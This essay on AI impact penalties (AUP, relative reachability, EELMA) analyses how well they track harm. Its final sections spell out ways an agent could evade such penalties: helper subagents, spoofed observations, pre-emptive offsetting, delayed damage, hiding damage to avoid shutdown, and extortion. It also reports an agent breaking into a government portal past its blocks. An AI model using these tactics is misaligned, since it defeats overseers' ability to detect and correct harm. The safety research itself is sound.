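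EELMA repeatedly samples an observation, the action that followed and a later observation from the same record of the agent at work. It uses a language model to convert them into lists of numbers. It then trains networks to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains observations from other records, once with the action and once without it. The difference between the networks' scores with and without the action estimates the logarithm above, and the average difference is the estimated empowerment.

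### How well the estimates work

In two small text games, a grid with movable boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, Song and colleagues could also calculate effective empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates ranked states in much the same order as the direct values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the researchers varied the wording of the observations in the grid game, direct counting was off by about 0.30 bits and EELMA by 0.05.

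The researchers hoped that empowerment would also indicate how capable an agent is without requiring a list of goals. They compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Estimated empowerment correlated strongly with task reward on three of the four sites, at between 0.83 and 0.94. It was unrelated to reward on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was higher than for simple counts of how varied the agent's behaviour was, the best of which reached 0.16.

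Two failures matter especially for a penalty built from these estimates. On a copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the simulation for outside websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its empowerment score while it failed its tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, smaller models made up invalid tool calls and received many different error messages. EELMA counted these messages as different futures, so the weakest models appeared to have the most control.

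The most promising result came from a modified version of one site, where the agent had to find login details on a hidden page before it could use the administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The average estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits for entering valid details and −0.09 bits for entering invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure is partly estimation error, but the difference suggests that the method can detect an action that gives an agent much more access.

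### What a penalty would still need

EELMA is a way to evaluate agents, and nobody should mistake it for an impact penalty. To turn it into one, a designer would first have to add a baseline. One possibility is

penalty = λ × max(empowerment after the default action − empowerment after the chosen action, 0)

where the default might be saving a draft instead of sending an email. EELMA can estimate empowerment for a particular state, but the designer would still need a prediction of the state that the default leads to.

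The measure would also have to cover what the agent could do, not just what it usually does. If an agent never consults a company's archive, deleting the archive would barely change the agent's effective empowerment, even though the agent and everyone else would lose an option. The estimate would need data from an agent that tries many goals, or a separate policy for each goal, which would bring back much of the computation AUP requires. It would also need new data whenever the agent's habits changed.

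Even a perfectly estimated total can hide a loss behind an equal gain, so a designer would have to estimate separate values for separate goals or kinds of future. The retail result also shows that some futures should not count as options at all, such as the different error messages an agent gets after deleting a database table.

Computing cost looks like a smaller obstacle. For WebArena, training the estimator added about 5% to the cost of collecting the agents' records. But a penalty would need many more estimates, because it would have to compare actions throughout training or use.

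### Losses the agent does not foresee

Every penalty in this section depends on a prediction, and an agent that does not expect to break a vase is not penalized for breaking it. Suppose the delivery robot's short route always breaks the vase, but the robot has rarely seen this happen and puts the chance at p. It then expects only a fraction p of the extra loss. The lowest weight that makes it take the long route rises from 2.5 to

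2.5 ÷ p

while the weight at which it stops delivering stays at 90. If the robot puts the chance at 10%, a weight between 25 and 90 still protects the vase. If it puts the chance below about 2.8%, no weight does.

Random errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose an action has no effect on a goal, but the robot's estimates of the goal's value after that action and after waiting are each 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently and with equal chance. The estimates agree half the time and differ by 0.2 otherwise, so the average penalty is 0.1, as large as the true penalty for the long route. More training data may reduce these errors, but until then a designer has to lower the penalty's weight to keep the robot working, which weakens the protection against real losses.

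The SafeLife procedure allows both kinds of error. The autoencoder learned from random wandering, and the auxiliary network stopped learning before the main training began. As the agent became more skilled, it could reach arrangements of cells that neither network had been trained on. This added skill would not have improved the penalty's predictions, because the agent and the auxiliary network were separate.

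Burden and colleagues found that PPO agents caused the most damage in episodes where they earned a middling reward. They suggested that these agents had only partly learned what to do, and that an agent could use a measure of its own confidence to decide when to be more careful. This would not help when an agent wrongly predicts, with high confidence, that the vase will survive.

EELMA detects an action's consequences from later observations in the same record, so it cannot detect a loss that appears only after the record ends. If an agent deletes a company's backups and finishes its task ten steps later, the loss may go unnoticed until someone tries to restore a file the following month.

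## Testing whether the penalty tracks harm

If the delivery robot could predict every consequence of its actions, its penalty would measure lost options accurately. The penalty might still be a poor guide to harm, because an action can harm someone without removing any options or remove options harmlessly.

### Two kinds of error

The table gives an example of each combination. The figures are AUP impacts, calculated with the robot's four auxiliary goals.

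| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| Options lost | Breaking the vase on the short route: 0.5 | Taking a vase that the owner has thrown out to the dump: 0.35 |
| Options kept | Opening a private letter, reading it and putting it back: 0 | Waiting: 0 |

Once the vase is at the dump, the robot can no longer arrange flowers in it or sell it. The values for those two tasks fall from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0, so the average change across all four values is 0.35, even though the owner wanted the vase gone. The owner would object to the robot reading the letter, but reading it changes none of the four values.

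If the owner asked for the trip to the dump, the designer can make up for the false alarm by setting the main reward high enough to outweigh the penalty. Changing the weight λ doesn't help with the letter, because its penalty is 0 before weighting.

Relative reachability also gives reading the letter an impact of 0, unless the state includes the robot's memory. If the robot keeps a permanent record of having read the letter, it can no longer reach any state without that record. Those are half of all states, so with γ at 1 the impact is 0.5. But a permanent record of the number on the office door would have the same impact. The measure could then detect that the robot had learned something, but not that the information was private.

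### A deleted database and a government portal

Software agents can make the same two errors. In a hypothetical case, an agent frees up disk space by deleting a company's production database, which has no backup. The designer's auxiliary goals are answering a customer's query, sending an invoice, compiling the monthly report and updating the home page, each with an attainable value of 0.9. The first three need the database, so their values fall to 0 and the average loss across the four goals is 0.675.

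If restoring a backup takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, the same three values fall only to about 0.81. The average loss is about 0.06, less than a tenth of what it was. Customers might still have spent a day without a service they depended on. A patient agent's penalty is therefore small for harm that is serious but temporary.

A real incident from June 2026 is closer to the letter. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. In September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia to explain that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out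 instructions without an account or password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the portal held only aggregated data but that the government still considered the breach serious. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent got around blocks that told it "no". On this evidence, the harm was the unauthorized access and the work of investigating it, not the exposure of patients' data.

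The table compares the database without a backup with the portal.

| Measure | Deleted database | Portal break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1, the maximum | About 0, if the agent could delete its test file |
| Relative reachability | Large | About 0, on the same condition |
| AUP, losses only | 0.675 | About 0 |
| AUP, all changes | 0.675 | Depends on how the agent estimates its access beforehand |
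| Losses to the operator's own goals | Large | Large only if keeping outsiders out is one of the goals |

A penalty on gains would not solve the problem, even though the agent gained access to a server. An attainable value assumes that the agent acts as well as possible, and the best way to read the internal files was to exploit the flaw. Suppose exploiting it takes one step and reading a file takes another. The file is then two steps away if the agent waits and one step away if it breaks in. With γ at 0.996, the goal of reading the file is worth 0.992 after waiting and 0.996 after the break-in, a gain of only 0.004.

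An estimator trained on ordinary visits to the portal would not account for the flaw. It might value the same goal at 0.05 while the agent is outside and 0.95 once the agent has access, a gain of 0.9. The larger gain is more useful as a warning, but it results from this omission, and a better estimator would make the penalty smaller.

### Five small worlds

The best-known test of AUP is the one by Turner and colleagues in 2019–20, which used five grid worlds. Each world contained one event that the researchers counted as a side effect:

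- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent cannot get it out again
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- **Correction:** disabling the off switch
- **Offset:** saving a vase on a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet on its way to a person

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. By default, the auxiliary set contained 30 random goals, and the researchers generated new ones for each trial. The agent learned the attainable values over 6,000 episodes. It acted at random for the first 4,000 episodes and a fifth of the time after that.

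The first experiments varied the settings of model-free AUP. In Options, it did best with γ at about 0.996. Its performance fell as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary values then took more experience to learn.

In the main comparison, most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The researchers changed one part of AUP at a time and also tested relative reachability and an agent with no penalty.

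| Agent | Difference from full AUP | Worlds failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | – | None |
| Model-free AUP | Does not simulate what follows an action | Correction |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the starting state | Correction, Interference |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Offset |
| Losses-only AUP | Ignores gains | Correction |
| Relative reachability | Counts states, ignores gains and compares with never having acted | Correction, Offset |
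| No penalty | – | Options, Damage, Correction |

Every agent with a penalty passed Options and Damage, so these worlds show that a penalty can prevent physical damage but not which penalty prevents it best. The versions differ in how they treat the off switch and in the faults that a poor baseline introduces. The agent with no penalty passed Offset and Interference because it had no penalty to avoid.

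The comparison is also weak evidence for counting goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues attributed AUP's better results to its stepwise baseline and to its counting gains. They expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds with the same two choices, but they did not run that version. When Turner republished the study in his 2022 thesis, he left relative reachability out of the table of results.

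### What success with random goals shows

Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough for the penalty to succeed in Options. They took this as evidence that attainable values are related, because otherwise a designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before one resembled "don't have side effects". Random goals also contain no information about what the designer forgot, so the result rules out the suspicion that the researchers had hidden the answer in the list of goals.

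The result may instead come from the design of the worlds. In Damage, bumping into the person removes them from the grid. This makes every state that contains the person unreachable, so a random goal that scores one of those states highly loses value. If the person had been hurt but kept walking, and the state had no record of the injury, the bump would have had no lasting effect on any attainable value. The penalty therefore applied to the injury only because the world represented it as a disappearance.

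Pushing the crate into the corner is also an irreversible change. None of the five worlds contained anything like the private letter, where the harm doesn't affect the agent's options. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty based on random goals can detect irreversible changes in a small world, but not how much of the harm in a real office or computer system consists of such changes.

In these worlds, reaching the goal square was a harmless way to lose options. It ended the episode, so its scaled impact was 1. Pushing the crate into the corner left the agent with some of its options, so its scaled impact was below 1. So AUP gave a larger impact to finishing the task than to the side effect.

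The agent still avoided the side effect because both routes to the goal ended the episode. With λ at 0.67, finishing earned 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 on either route, and only the harmful route incurred a further deduction for the crate. A penalty can therefore steer an agent toward the less harmful of two ways to do a task even when the penalty ranks unrelated actions poorly.

### Toxic waste and harmless waste

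Lindner and colleagues use a chemical plant to show what happens when a penalty measures the size of an effect and not its value. An AI system can choose among reactions that give off different waste products, and it incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction earns 10 and releases 2 tonnes of mostly toxic waste, while another earns 10 and releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. The totals are

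toxic reaction: 10 − 2λ

harmless reaction: 10 − 5λ

The toxic reaction has a higher total than the harmless one at every weight λ above 0. Once λ exceeds 5, the system shuts the plant down, so no weight makes it choose the harmless reaction.

Mass is a much cruder measure than attainable value. If one auxiliary goal were to raise fish downstream, toxic waste would lower the attainable value of that goal, but oxygen would not. Lindner and colleagues accept that AUP can reflect such differences, but point out that the designer must then supply value functions that are right for every situation the plant might reach. The designer could again leave something out, which is the risk the penalty was supposed to reduce.

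They also object that an impact penalty discourages good surprises. If the plant discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide, people would want the plant to use it, but the penalty would discourage that. This objection is weaker against a version of AUP that counts only losses, because that version would penalize the discovery only if it made some auxiliary goal harder to achieve.

Lindner and colleagues add that the problem of movements altering the weather gets worse as an agent gets better at prediction, because it foresees more of these changes. A large penalty for an unusual action, such as firing a weapon, would rarely interfere with a task, but nearly every task requires movement. Describing the world in less detail helps only partly, because a change in the weather is visible even in a coarse description. AUP has some protection against this problem, which they do not discuss.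 If the agent's movement shifts rain from Tuesday to Wednesday, the value of having a picnic at some point that week hardly changes.

### Whether a measure can do without values

Daniel Filan raised a more general version of the problem in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. An agent that steered a hurricane into an important city would have caused a side effect. He asked what distinguishes this from other changes to the weather, except that people care only about the first. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, replied that a measure probably can't be both independent of values and useful.

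Suppose two offices each contain a vase and are identical except that one owner treasures the vase and the other wants to get rid of it. Taking the vase to the dump changes the same states and removes the same options in both offices, so any measure calculated only from states and options must give the same result, even though only one owner has lost something they wanted.

One reply from the 2019 discussion of impact measures is that a measure may use some information about values if it needs less than a complete reward would. The designer could include goals that use the contents of an office and let the main reward make exceptions, such as the trip to the dump. This works as long as the exceptions are mostly things someone asked for.

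Turner gave another reply in his thesis, using the game in which the agent learns its true objective only after acting. Until then, the agent tries to do well on average across the objectives a person might plausibly give it. In this game, a side effect is anything that makes the eventual objective harder to achieve.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner will ask for flowers in the vase and a 5% chance that the owner will ask it to sell the vase. Breaking the vase lowers its expected performance by

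0.1 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.11

If the vase is next to the bins, the chances might be 1% and 0%, and the loss would be only 0.008. The robot can now treat the two vases differently, but only because the probabilities include information about what the owner wants. The letter remains a problem, because people expect privacy without assigning it as a task.

A designer could also have the robot ask a question when the measured impact is high, instead of deducting the impact from its reward. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high value could indicate that the designer should give feedback, especially when it conflicts with the task reward. The robot would then ask about the vase by the bins, and a false alarm would take a few seconds of the owner's time. But the robot would still read the letter without asking, because reading it has a measured impact of 0.

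### Penalizing harm directly

A designer who can detect harm can penalize it without measuring lost options. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested this on pairs of language-model agents that shared a code repository. Each agent had its own task and could edit only its own files. One agent's task needed a change to a file that the other owned, and a reviewer was supposed to approve such changes. When the reviewer stopped responding, the owner often made the change without approval as a favour.

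Some of these favours broke software that belonged to absent teams. In the tasks built to allow this, the obvious edit caused a failure but a more careful one did not. In one task, an agent needed larger pages of data. Raising the shared page-size limit from 100 to 1,000 affected every service, while adding a separate limit for that agent affected nobody else. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if an absent team's tests failed after the change and passed again once it was reversed.

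The penalty experiment ran one model, GPT-6-Luna, on 200 such tasks in each condition. The penalty reduced the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with a favour from 77.5% to 70.5%. Two other conditions had no penalty but gave agents feedback after a failure, either a list of the files they had edited or the exact change responsible.

| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
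|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback on harm | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Harm penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| List of edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Exact change responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. The agents helped less overall but did more harmless favours than before, so they must often have switched to a careful edit instead of refusing. In one task, though, the owner had originally made a harmless change, but in the penalty condition it said it had no objection and still left the file alone.

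Agents in the penalty condition also received repeated feedback about harm, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Feedback that identified the exact change reduced harmful favours about as much as the penalty condition did, and agents who received it helped more often than agents with no feedback. The deduction itself may therefore have done little except make agents more reluctant to help.

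A penalty on the agent's own lost options would probably have missed most of this harm. The owner could undo its edit at any time, so a harmful edit would hardly reduce what it could achieve later. Choudhury and colleagues also built a second version of each task in which the same edit was harmless because no absent team depended on the file. The agents had the same tasks and permissions in both versions, so a penalty on lost options would be the same for both edits unless an auxiliary goal concerned the absent team's software.

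In one case, the harm came from giving others more options. One service needed to read some secret keys, but the owner gave access to a whole group of services. A penalty that counted only losses would have been zero for this change. In the penalty condition, the agents instead created a new role with that service as its only member.

Direct penalties have the opposite weakness. The researchers could penalize the broken software because they had written tests that detected it. If nobody had foreseen that kind of failure, the agent would have received no deduction and no feedback. A penalty on lost options might still work for damage that nobody foresaw. Testing only harms that have a detector therefore favors the direct penalty, while testing only irreversible damage favors the penalty on lost options.

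### A test procedure

Before testing a penalty, the designer should decide what it is supposed to do. A penalty might reliably detect the destruction of things that the agent cannot replace and still be a poor measure of harm in general. The test should include cases that could disprove the broader claim:

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| Permanent loss that people mind | Deleting a database that has no backup |
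| Permanent loss that nobody minds | Deleting expired files |
| Harm that leaves everything in place | Reading private letters |
| Serious but temporary harm | A day without a service |
| Harm through added options | Giving a whole group access to secret keys |
| Loss of something only people can use | Breaking a vase that the robot could never have used |
| Change that the agent did not cause | An owner giving away a vase |

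Each harmful case needs a harmless counterpart that is as similar as possible. People who have not seen the auxiliary goals should write the cases, because those who have seen them may choose damage that the goals already cover. The people affected should rate the harm before anyone calculates an impact.

In the first stage, the designer calculates the impact of every case without the penalty weight, then pairs each harmful case with each harmless one. The score is the share of pairs in which the harmful case has the larger impact, with ties counting as half. A measure unrelated to harm would score about 50%.

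For the robot, the harmful cases have impacts of 0.5 and 0, and the harmless ones 0.35 and 0. Breaking the vase has a larger impact than either harmless case. Reading the letter has a smaller impact than the trip to the dump and the same impact as waiting. The score is therefore 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%. Four cases are far too few to judge a penalty, but they show why an average can mislead, since this measure always detects the broken vase and never detects the reading of the letter. The designer should report a separate score for each kind of harm, and another for pairs of actions that complete the same task, because the penalty has to influence the choice between them.

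In the second stage, the agent acts. The designer chooses λ using only the agent's success at its task, then runs the agent in environments that weren't used to choose λ. Lindner and colleagues recommend a sequence of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. Their example is a trading system tested on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs.

The designer should record how often the agent completes its task, causes harm, interferes with events it did not cause, and passes up a harmless action. An agent that does less will usually cause less harm, so comparing the penalized agent only with an unpenalized one would overstate the penalty's benefit. A better comparison is an agent that loses a fixed amount of reward for every action except the no-op, with the amount adjusted so that both agents complete the same share of tasks. A simple penalty on any change to the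 state is also worth comparing, since in SafeLife it sometimes protected the green cells better than AUP did. Where tests can detect the harm, the designer should also try a direct penalty for it and, separately, feedback without a penalty.

A test also needs enough runs to detect rare harm. If an agent causes no harm in 50 independent runs, its true rate of harm could still be about 6%, because an agent with that rate would complete 50 harmless runs about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 harmless runs.

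The designer should decide beforehand which results would count against the penalty. These should include:

- a score near 50% on pairs of actions that complete the same task
- no less harm than with the fixed deduction, at the same rate of task completion
- protection that disappears when the designer removes the goals that mention the damaged object
- harm that the agent does not cause without the penalty, such as blocking a door to keep the owner from giving away a vase

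If the penalty stops protecting an object when the goals that mention it are removed, the penalty is working as a list of things to protect. It may still be useful, but the designer can't rely on it to prevent damage that nobody thought of. A designer who adds a privacy goal after seeing the robot read a letter also needs new test cases, because the old ones can no longer reveal what the list leaves out.

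## How an agent could cause harm at a low penalty

The delivery robot incurs no penalty for reading a private letter because none of its auxiliary goals concerns privacy. Two of the goals do depend on the vase, so breaking it should incur a large penalty. But an agent that plans well enough might find a way to break the vase that keeps the measured impact near zero. If that plan has the highest total reward, the agent has a reason to choose it.

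Experiments have produced only simple cases of this, such as offsetting and an agent disabling its off switch under one version of AUP. The more elaborate plans remain thought experiments because the grid worlds had no parts for building other machines and nobody to mislead. These thought experiments are arguments about what a penalty rewards, and a trained agent might never discover such plans.

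### A helper that breaks the vase

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner claimed that under AUP, creating a high-impact successor has about the same impact as being one. Stuart Armstrong disputed this in a series of posts, combined in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). He argued that an agent could build a second machine (a subagent) to pursue the main goal while the agent's own attainable values stay where inaction would have left them.

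Suppose the delivery robot builds a helper from spare parts. The helper carries the parcel along the short route and breaks the vase. The helper also has instructions to assist if the robot ever starts on one of its auxiliary goals, by supplying whatever the robot needs to do as well as it could have done after waiting. It would hand over a second vase that it keeps locked away, clear up the shards or fetch the parcel back. The robot's four attainable values therefore stay at 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the penalty is zero. But the robot never starts on those goals, so the helper never replaces the owner's broken vase.

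If building the helper takes a little time and reduces the main reward to 9.5, the totals are

helper: 9.5

short route: 10 − 0.5λ

long route: 9 − 0.1λ

Below a weight λ of 1, the robot breaks the vase itself. Above 1, it builds the helper. No weight protects the vase.

A strict penalty can even cause the damage. If the helper took so long to build that the plan earned only 8, the robot would take the long route at weights between 2.5 and 10 and build the helper at any weight above 10. A designer who started at a weight of 200, intending to lower it until the robot delivered something, would see a successful delivery on the first attempt.

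The penalty is weak because it relies on attainable values, which measure how well the robot could do if it switched to another goal. It assumes that what would happen after a switch is a good guide to what happens without one. The helper makes this assumption false, because its instructions take effect only if the robot switches.

In Armstrong's example, an agent on a grid earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent itself could reach a red button. Assembling a helper on the spot does not change that, so it incurs no penalty. The agent programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and anything at all afterwards, and only then attaches the helper's legs. The two idle turns ensure that the helper could not get in the agent's way if the agent set off for the red button at once. From then on, the agent does nothing. The stepwise baseline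 compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

He also gave a more general construction. Suppose the helper can tell on its first turn whether the agent has begun to pursue an auxiliary goal g. If it has, the helper takes itself apart and leaves the agent where it would have been. Otherwise the helper pursues the main goal. Then

Q(g, build the helper) = Q(g, ∅)

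for every auxiliary goal at once, so a longer list of goals does not help. The agent has to settle the helper's program before finishing its body, because a finished helper that the agent could still reprogram would itself increase what the agent could achieve. A commenter objected that the standard theory does not allow one agent to read another's mind. Armstrong replied that a visible signal would be enough, such as the direction in which the agent moves.

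### Helpers under the inaction baseline

The inaction baseline compares the present with a world where the agent never acted, so waiting no longer brings the penalty to zero. The helper's actions now count if they change what the agent could achieve. Armstrong found that the result depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses.

A penalty on gains is fairly easy to escape. Suppose the helper takes the master key. If it obeyed the robot, the robot could have it unlock the cleaning cupboard, and the value of sweeping would rise. If it ignores the robot's orders, the robot's values don't change, so the robot avoids the penalty by giving up control. Counting the helper's abilities as the robot's own would require a definition of a helper. Armstrong compared a programmed machine with a boulder rolling past the red button. Physics determines what both do, and he saw no principled way to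 ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn.

A penalty on losses works better. In one version of the grid, the agent has to give its own legs to the helper. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, and the penalty counts that loss. The agent can avoid the penalty only by keeping a helper that would press the button on request. In that case the agent keeps its options, so the penalty works as defined.

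That does not help the owner of the vase. The delivery robot also keeps its options because it could still have the second vase, but the owner could not. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline would do better here if its states distinguished the original vase from the replacement. Armstrong likewise thought that subagents undermined the spirit of AUP much more than that of relative reachability. AUP was meant to limit an agent's power, and a subagent can hold that power instead.

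With a penalty on all changes, the agent needs a helper that keeps its values for the auxiliary goals from rising or falling. Armstrong compares this to a person who spends their cash to keep little in their pocket but always carries a bank card. More auxiliary goals make the balance harder to achieve, but the plan only needs a lower penalty than other useful plans. In the extreme case, the agent sits in a box inside a far more powerful machine that would obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

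### False observations

In 2018, Turner had listed several other ways an agent could evade AUP. In the first, the agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it observations that suit that goal. The delivery robot could mount a screen in front of its camera. Whenever the robot set out to arrange flowers, the screen would show flowers in an intact vase, so the value of that goal would stay at 0.8 even after the real vase broke.

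This works if the auxiliary goals are scored on what the agent observes. The penalty relies on observations following the state of the world, and the device removes that link. The risk extends beyond Turner's 2018 design, whose utility functions score histories of actions and observations. In SafeLife, the auxiliary reward also came from images of the screen, although the agent could change the image only by changing the game.

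Armstrong showed that the 2018 measure can give a dangerous action about the same total penalty as doing nothing. In his example, the agent's first action can be either to do nothing or to release an unrestricted subagent. The subagent may transform the world while making all the agent's later observations look as if nothing had happened. For every utility function that treats one of these actions in a certain way, there is another with a description of about the same length that treats the other action the same way. The measure weights utility functions by the length of their descriptions, so the two actions get similar total penalties.

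The obvious fix is to use goals about the world itself, such as whether the vase is whole. Armstrong agreed that this would work but thought it was close to an older proposal of his called "twenty billion questions", which measures impact through a huge list of facts about the world. The designer then needs a list that covers whatever the agent might damage, and AUP was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

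### Penalties cancelled in advance

Turner's proof against ordinary offsetting doesn't stop an agent from making later penalties smaller before they arise.

Suppose the robot orders a replacement vase before it sets off. A second vase would add little to what the robot can do, so the order has an impact of only 0.02. When the robot then breaks the first vase, the value of arranging flowers falls from 0.8 to 0.7 instead of to 0, and the value of selling a vase falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The short route's impact drops from 0.5 to 0.2, or 0.22 including the order. The robot now takes the short route at any weight below about 8.3, up from 2.5, even though the owner loses just as much as before if the vase was an heirloom.

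This plan violates the assumption that the penalties for its separate steps add up to a fair measure of the damage. The penalty compares each step separately with doing nothing, and by the time the vase breaks, the replacement is on its way in both situations.

### Delayed effects

An agent could also delay the damage until after the measured period. Turner's 2018 design divides time into long epochs and covers a limited number of steps ahead, so the agent could use some mechanism to postpone the damage until after the epoch or the last covered step. The penalty depends on serious effects appearing before then.

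Discounted rollouts have no cut-off, but they leave nearly the same gap. Suppose the robot props the vase on a wedge that will give way 500 steps later, and γ is 0.99. The loss of the vase and the mess on the floor then count for less than 1% of their full size, and the short route's impact falls from 0.5 to about 0.103, compared with 0.1 for the long route. The robot therefore prefers the short route whenever the penalty weight is low enough for it to deliver the parcel at all.

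Turner's remedy was to measure impact both immediately and at the end of the plan and use the larger figure. This catches effects that fade before the plan ends, but not those that start after the epoch. He also noted that the penalty captures less long-term impact as an epoch nears its end, so an agent might wait until then to act. People could commit to shutting down any agent that did nothing for a long time and then resumed, but he left open how reliable that would be.

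Of the ways an agent could cause harm at a low penalty, delay has the most experimental support, although neither of the agents tested built a mechanism to postpone damage. When model-free AUP disabled its off switch, the delay before shutdown was already part of the test world. In Turner's dog test, an agent chose its timing to keep its penalty low, but the result was harmless.

### Concealment

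If the owner sees the broken vase and switches the robot off, all four of its values fall to 0, and the short route's impact rises from 0.5 to 0.725. By hiding the shards until the owner has gone home, the robot avoids this increase and saves 2.25 units of reward at a weight of 10. It could also lock the owner out of the room. The penalty relies on people reacting to the damage, which they can do only if they notice it.

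An AUP agent avoids changing the probability that people will switch it off, so Turner expected it to avoid actions they might disapprove of. He accepted that it might still do small amounts of harm if it was practically sure nobody would find out. One reader imagined a worse case, in which an agent extorts a group of people and forces them to keep the extortion secret from anyone who could switch the agent off.

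If the penalty left out human reactions, the robot would have no reason for concealment, but it could persuade a cleaner to clear the vase out of its way, and whatever the cleaner did to the vase would not count. A commenter on Turner's earlier post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* saw a trade-off between baselines. The stepwise baseline probably prevents offsetting but allows the agent to work through people, while the inaction baseline does the opposite. Turner had worried that an agent penalized for human reactions would try to keep people from doing anything. The commenter doubted this, because immobilizing people is itself a large effect, and thought the agent might instead avoid influencing them unduly.

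### Requiring every action to advance the main goal

Turner proposed a single rule, intent verification, to counter all the tactics he had listed. Every action in a plan must leave the agent better able to achieve its main goal than doing nothing would. Any other action gets a scaled penalty of 1.01, high enough that the agent never takes it. Under this rule, the robot could not put a screen in front of its camera or order a second vase, because neither brings the parcel closer to its recipient.

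The rule works only if actions are fine-grained. If "go to the storeroom and prepare for the delivery" counts as one action, it can include ordering the vase and still pass. For coarse actions, Turner suggested letting the agent choose only between doing nothing and the best action for its main goal, until that action had too large an impact.

A helper is harder to exclude than a screen because assembling a machine that will deliver the parcel does advance the delivery. The instruction to supply substitutes does not, so the rule would exclude that instruction if the robot gave it separately, but not if the robot loaded the whole program at once.

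Armstrong's main objection was that the rule cannot distinguish honest restraint from evasion, because any plan short of the best one for the main goal includes steps that set that goal back. Turner replied that a restrained step can still be better than doing nothing, since one paperclip is better than none, but he considered it an open question how far this holds. Armstrong answered with the example of a machine that prompts the agent for the number of paperclips to make. The agent enters 1, and the machine prompts it to confirm that it doesn't want more. Confirming the order is worse for making paperclips than changing it, but it is what a low-impact agent should do.

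Turner's reply fails for the delivery robot. Suppose each step of waiting reduces the robot's reward by 1%. After waiting one step, it could still get 9.9 by the short route. The long route would give it only 9, which is worse than waiting, so the rule forbids it. The rule allows the short route, which gives 10. Dividing the long route into small steps makes no difference, because the rule forbids the first step away from the short route. The rule allows the long route only when a deadline is so close that waiting would mean no delivery.

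Another reader found a similar effect. In a predictable world where a plan works equally well at any time, acting early is no better than waiting, so the agent waits until the last possible moment. Turner agreed but did not expect such situations to be common.

### Replies to the subagent problem

Measuring the penalty by other people's options, as some proposals already do, makes the helper much less useful to the robot. The owner's options shrink when the vase breaks, no matter which machine breaks it. The helper could promise the owner a substitute, as it did the robot. The robot would never ask for it, but the owner might, and the helper would then have to produce a vase.

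An impact measure that does not depend on the agent's own position still needs the right baseline. Armstrong examined such measures in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. With an inaction baseline, building a helper gains the agent nothing, because the measure covers the helper's effects too. The measure fails with a simple stepwise baseline, because an agent that waits is always compared with itself waiting.

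A commenter replied that this was unfair to the stepwise baseline, which needs inaction rollouts to detect any delayed effect, whether or not a helper is involved. If the rollout predicts what the helper will do, the penalty can apply when the agent builds the helper. The designer would also have to choose auxiliary goals that count an outcome no matter who causes it. One such goal might reward reaching any state except the one before the helper existed.

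Armstrong had three answers:

- Rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the helper. A limit on what the agent is able to do then becomes a limit on what the helper actually does. In one of his grids, the agent must not gain the ability to teleport, but the helper may gain it as long as it never presses the red button.
- He thought that the proposed goals required a way to recognize subagents. The commenter disagreed, because the designer only has to identify the starting state.
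- Showing that the helper incurs some penalty is not enough, because it has to incur more than other useful plans do. A helper has such fine control over the outcome that its penalty might be the lowest available.

The commenter accepted the comparison in the last point but maintained that the penalty would reflect any impact the helper actually had. Whether the penalty would reflect the loss of the vase depends on the list of goals. The loss would lower a goal's score in the rollout if the score depends on this particular vase, but not if any vase would do.

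Another reader thought simple formulas might never be enough. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, responsibility depends on Carl's age and many other facts, so a reliable measure might need to include details of the environment. Turner called responsibility a red herring and pointed out that simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

Nayebi assumes that any agents the first agent creates inherit its five scores. This rules out the unrestricted helper in the proof, but a designer would still need a way to make created agents inherit the scores.

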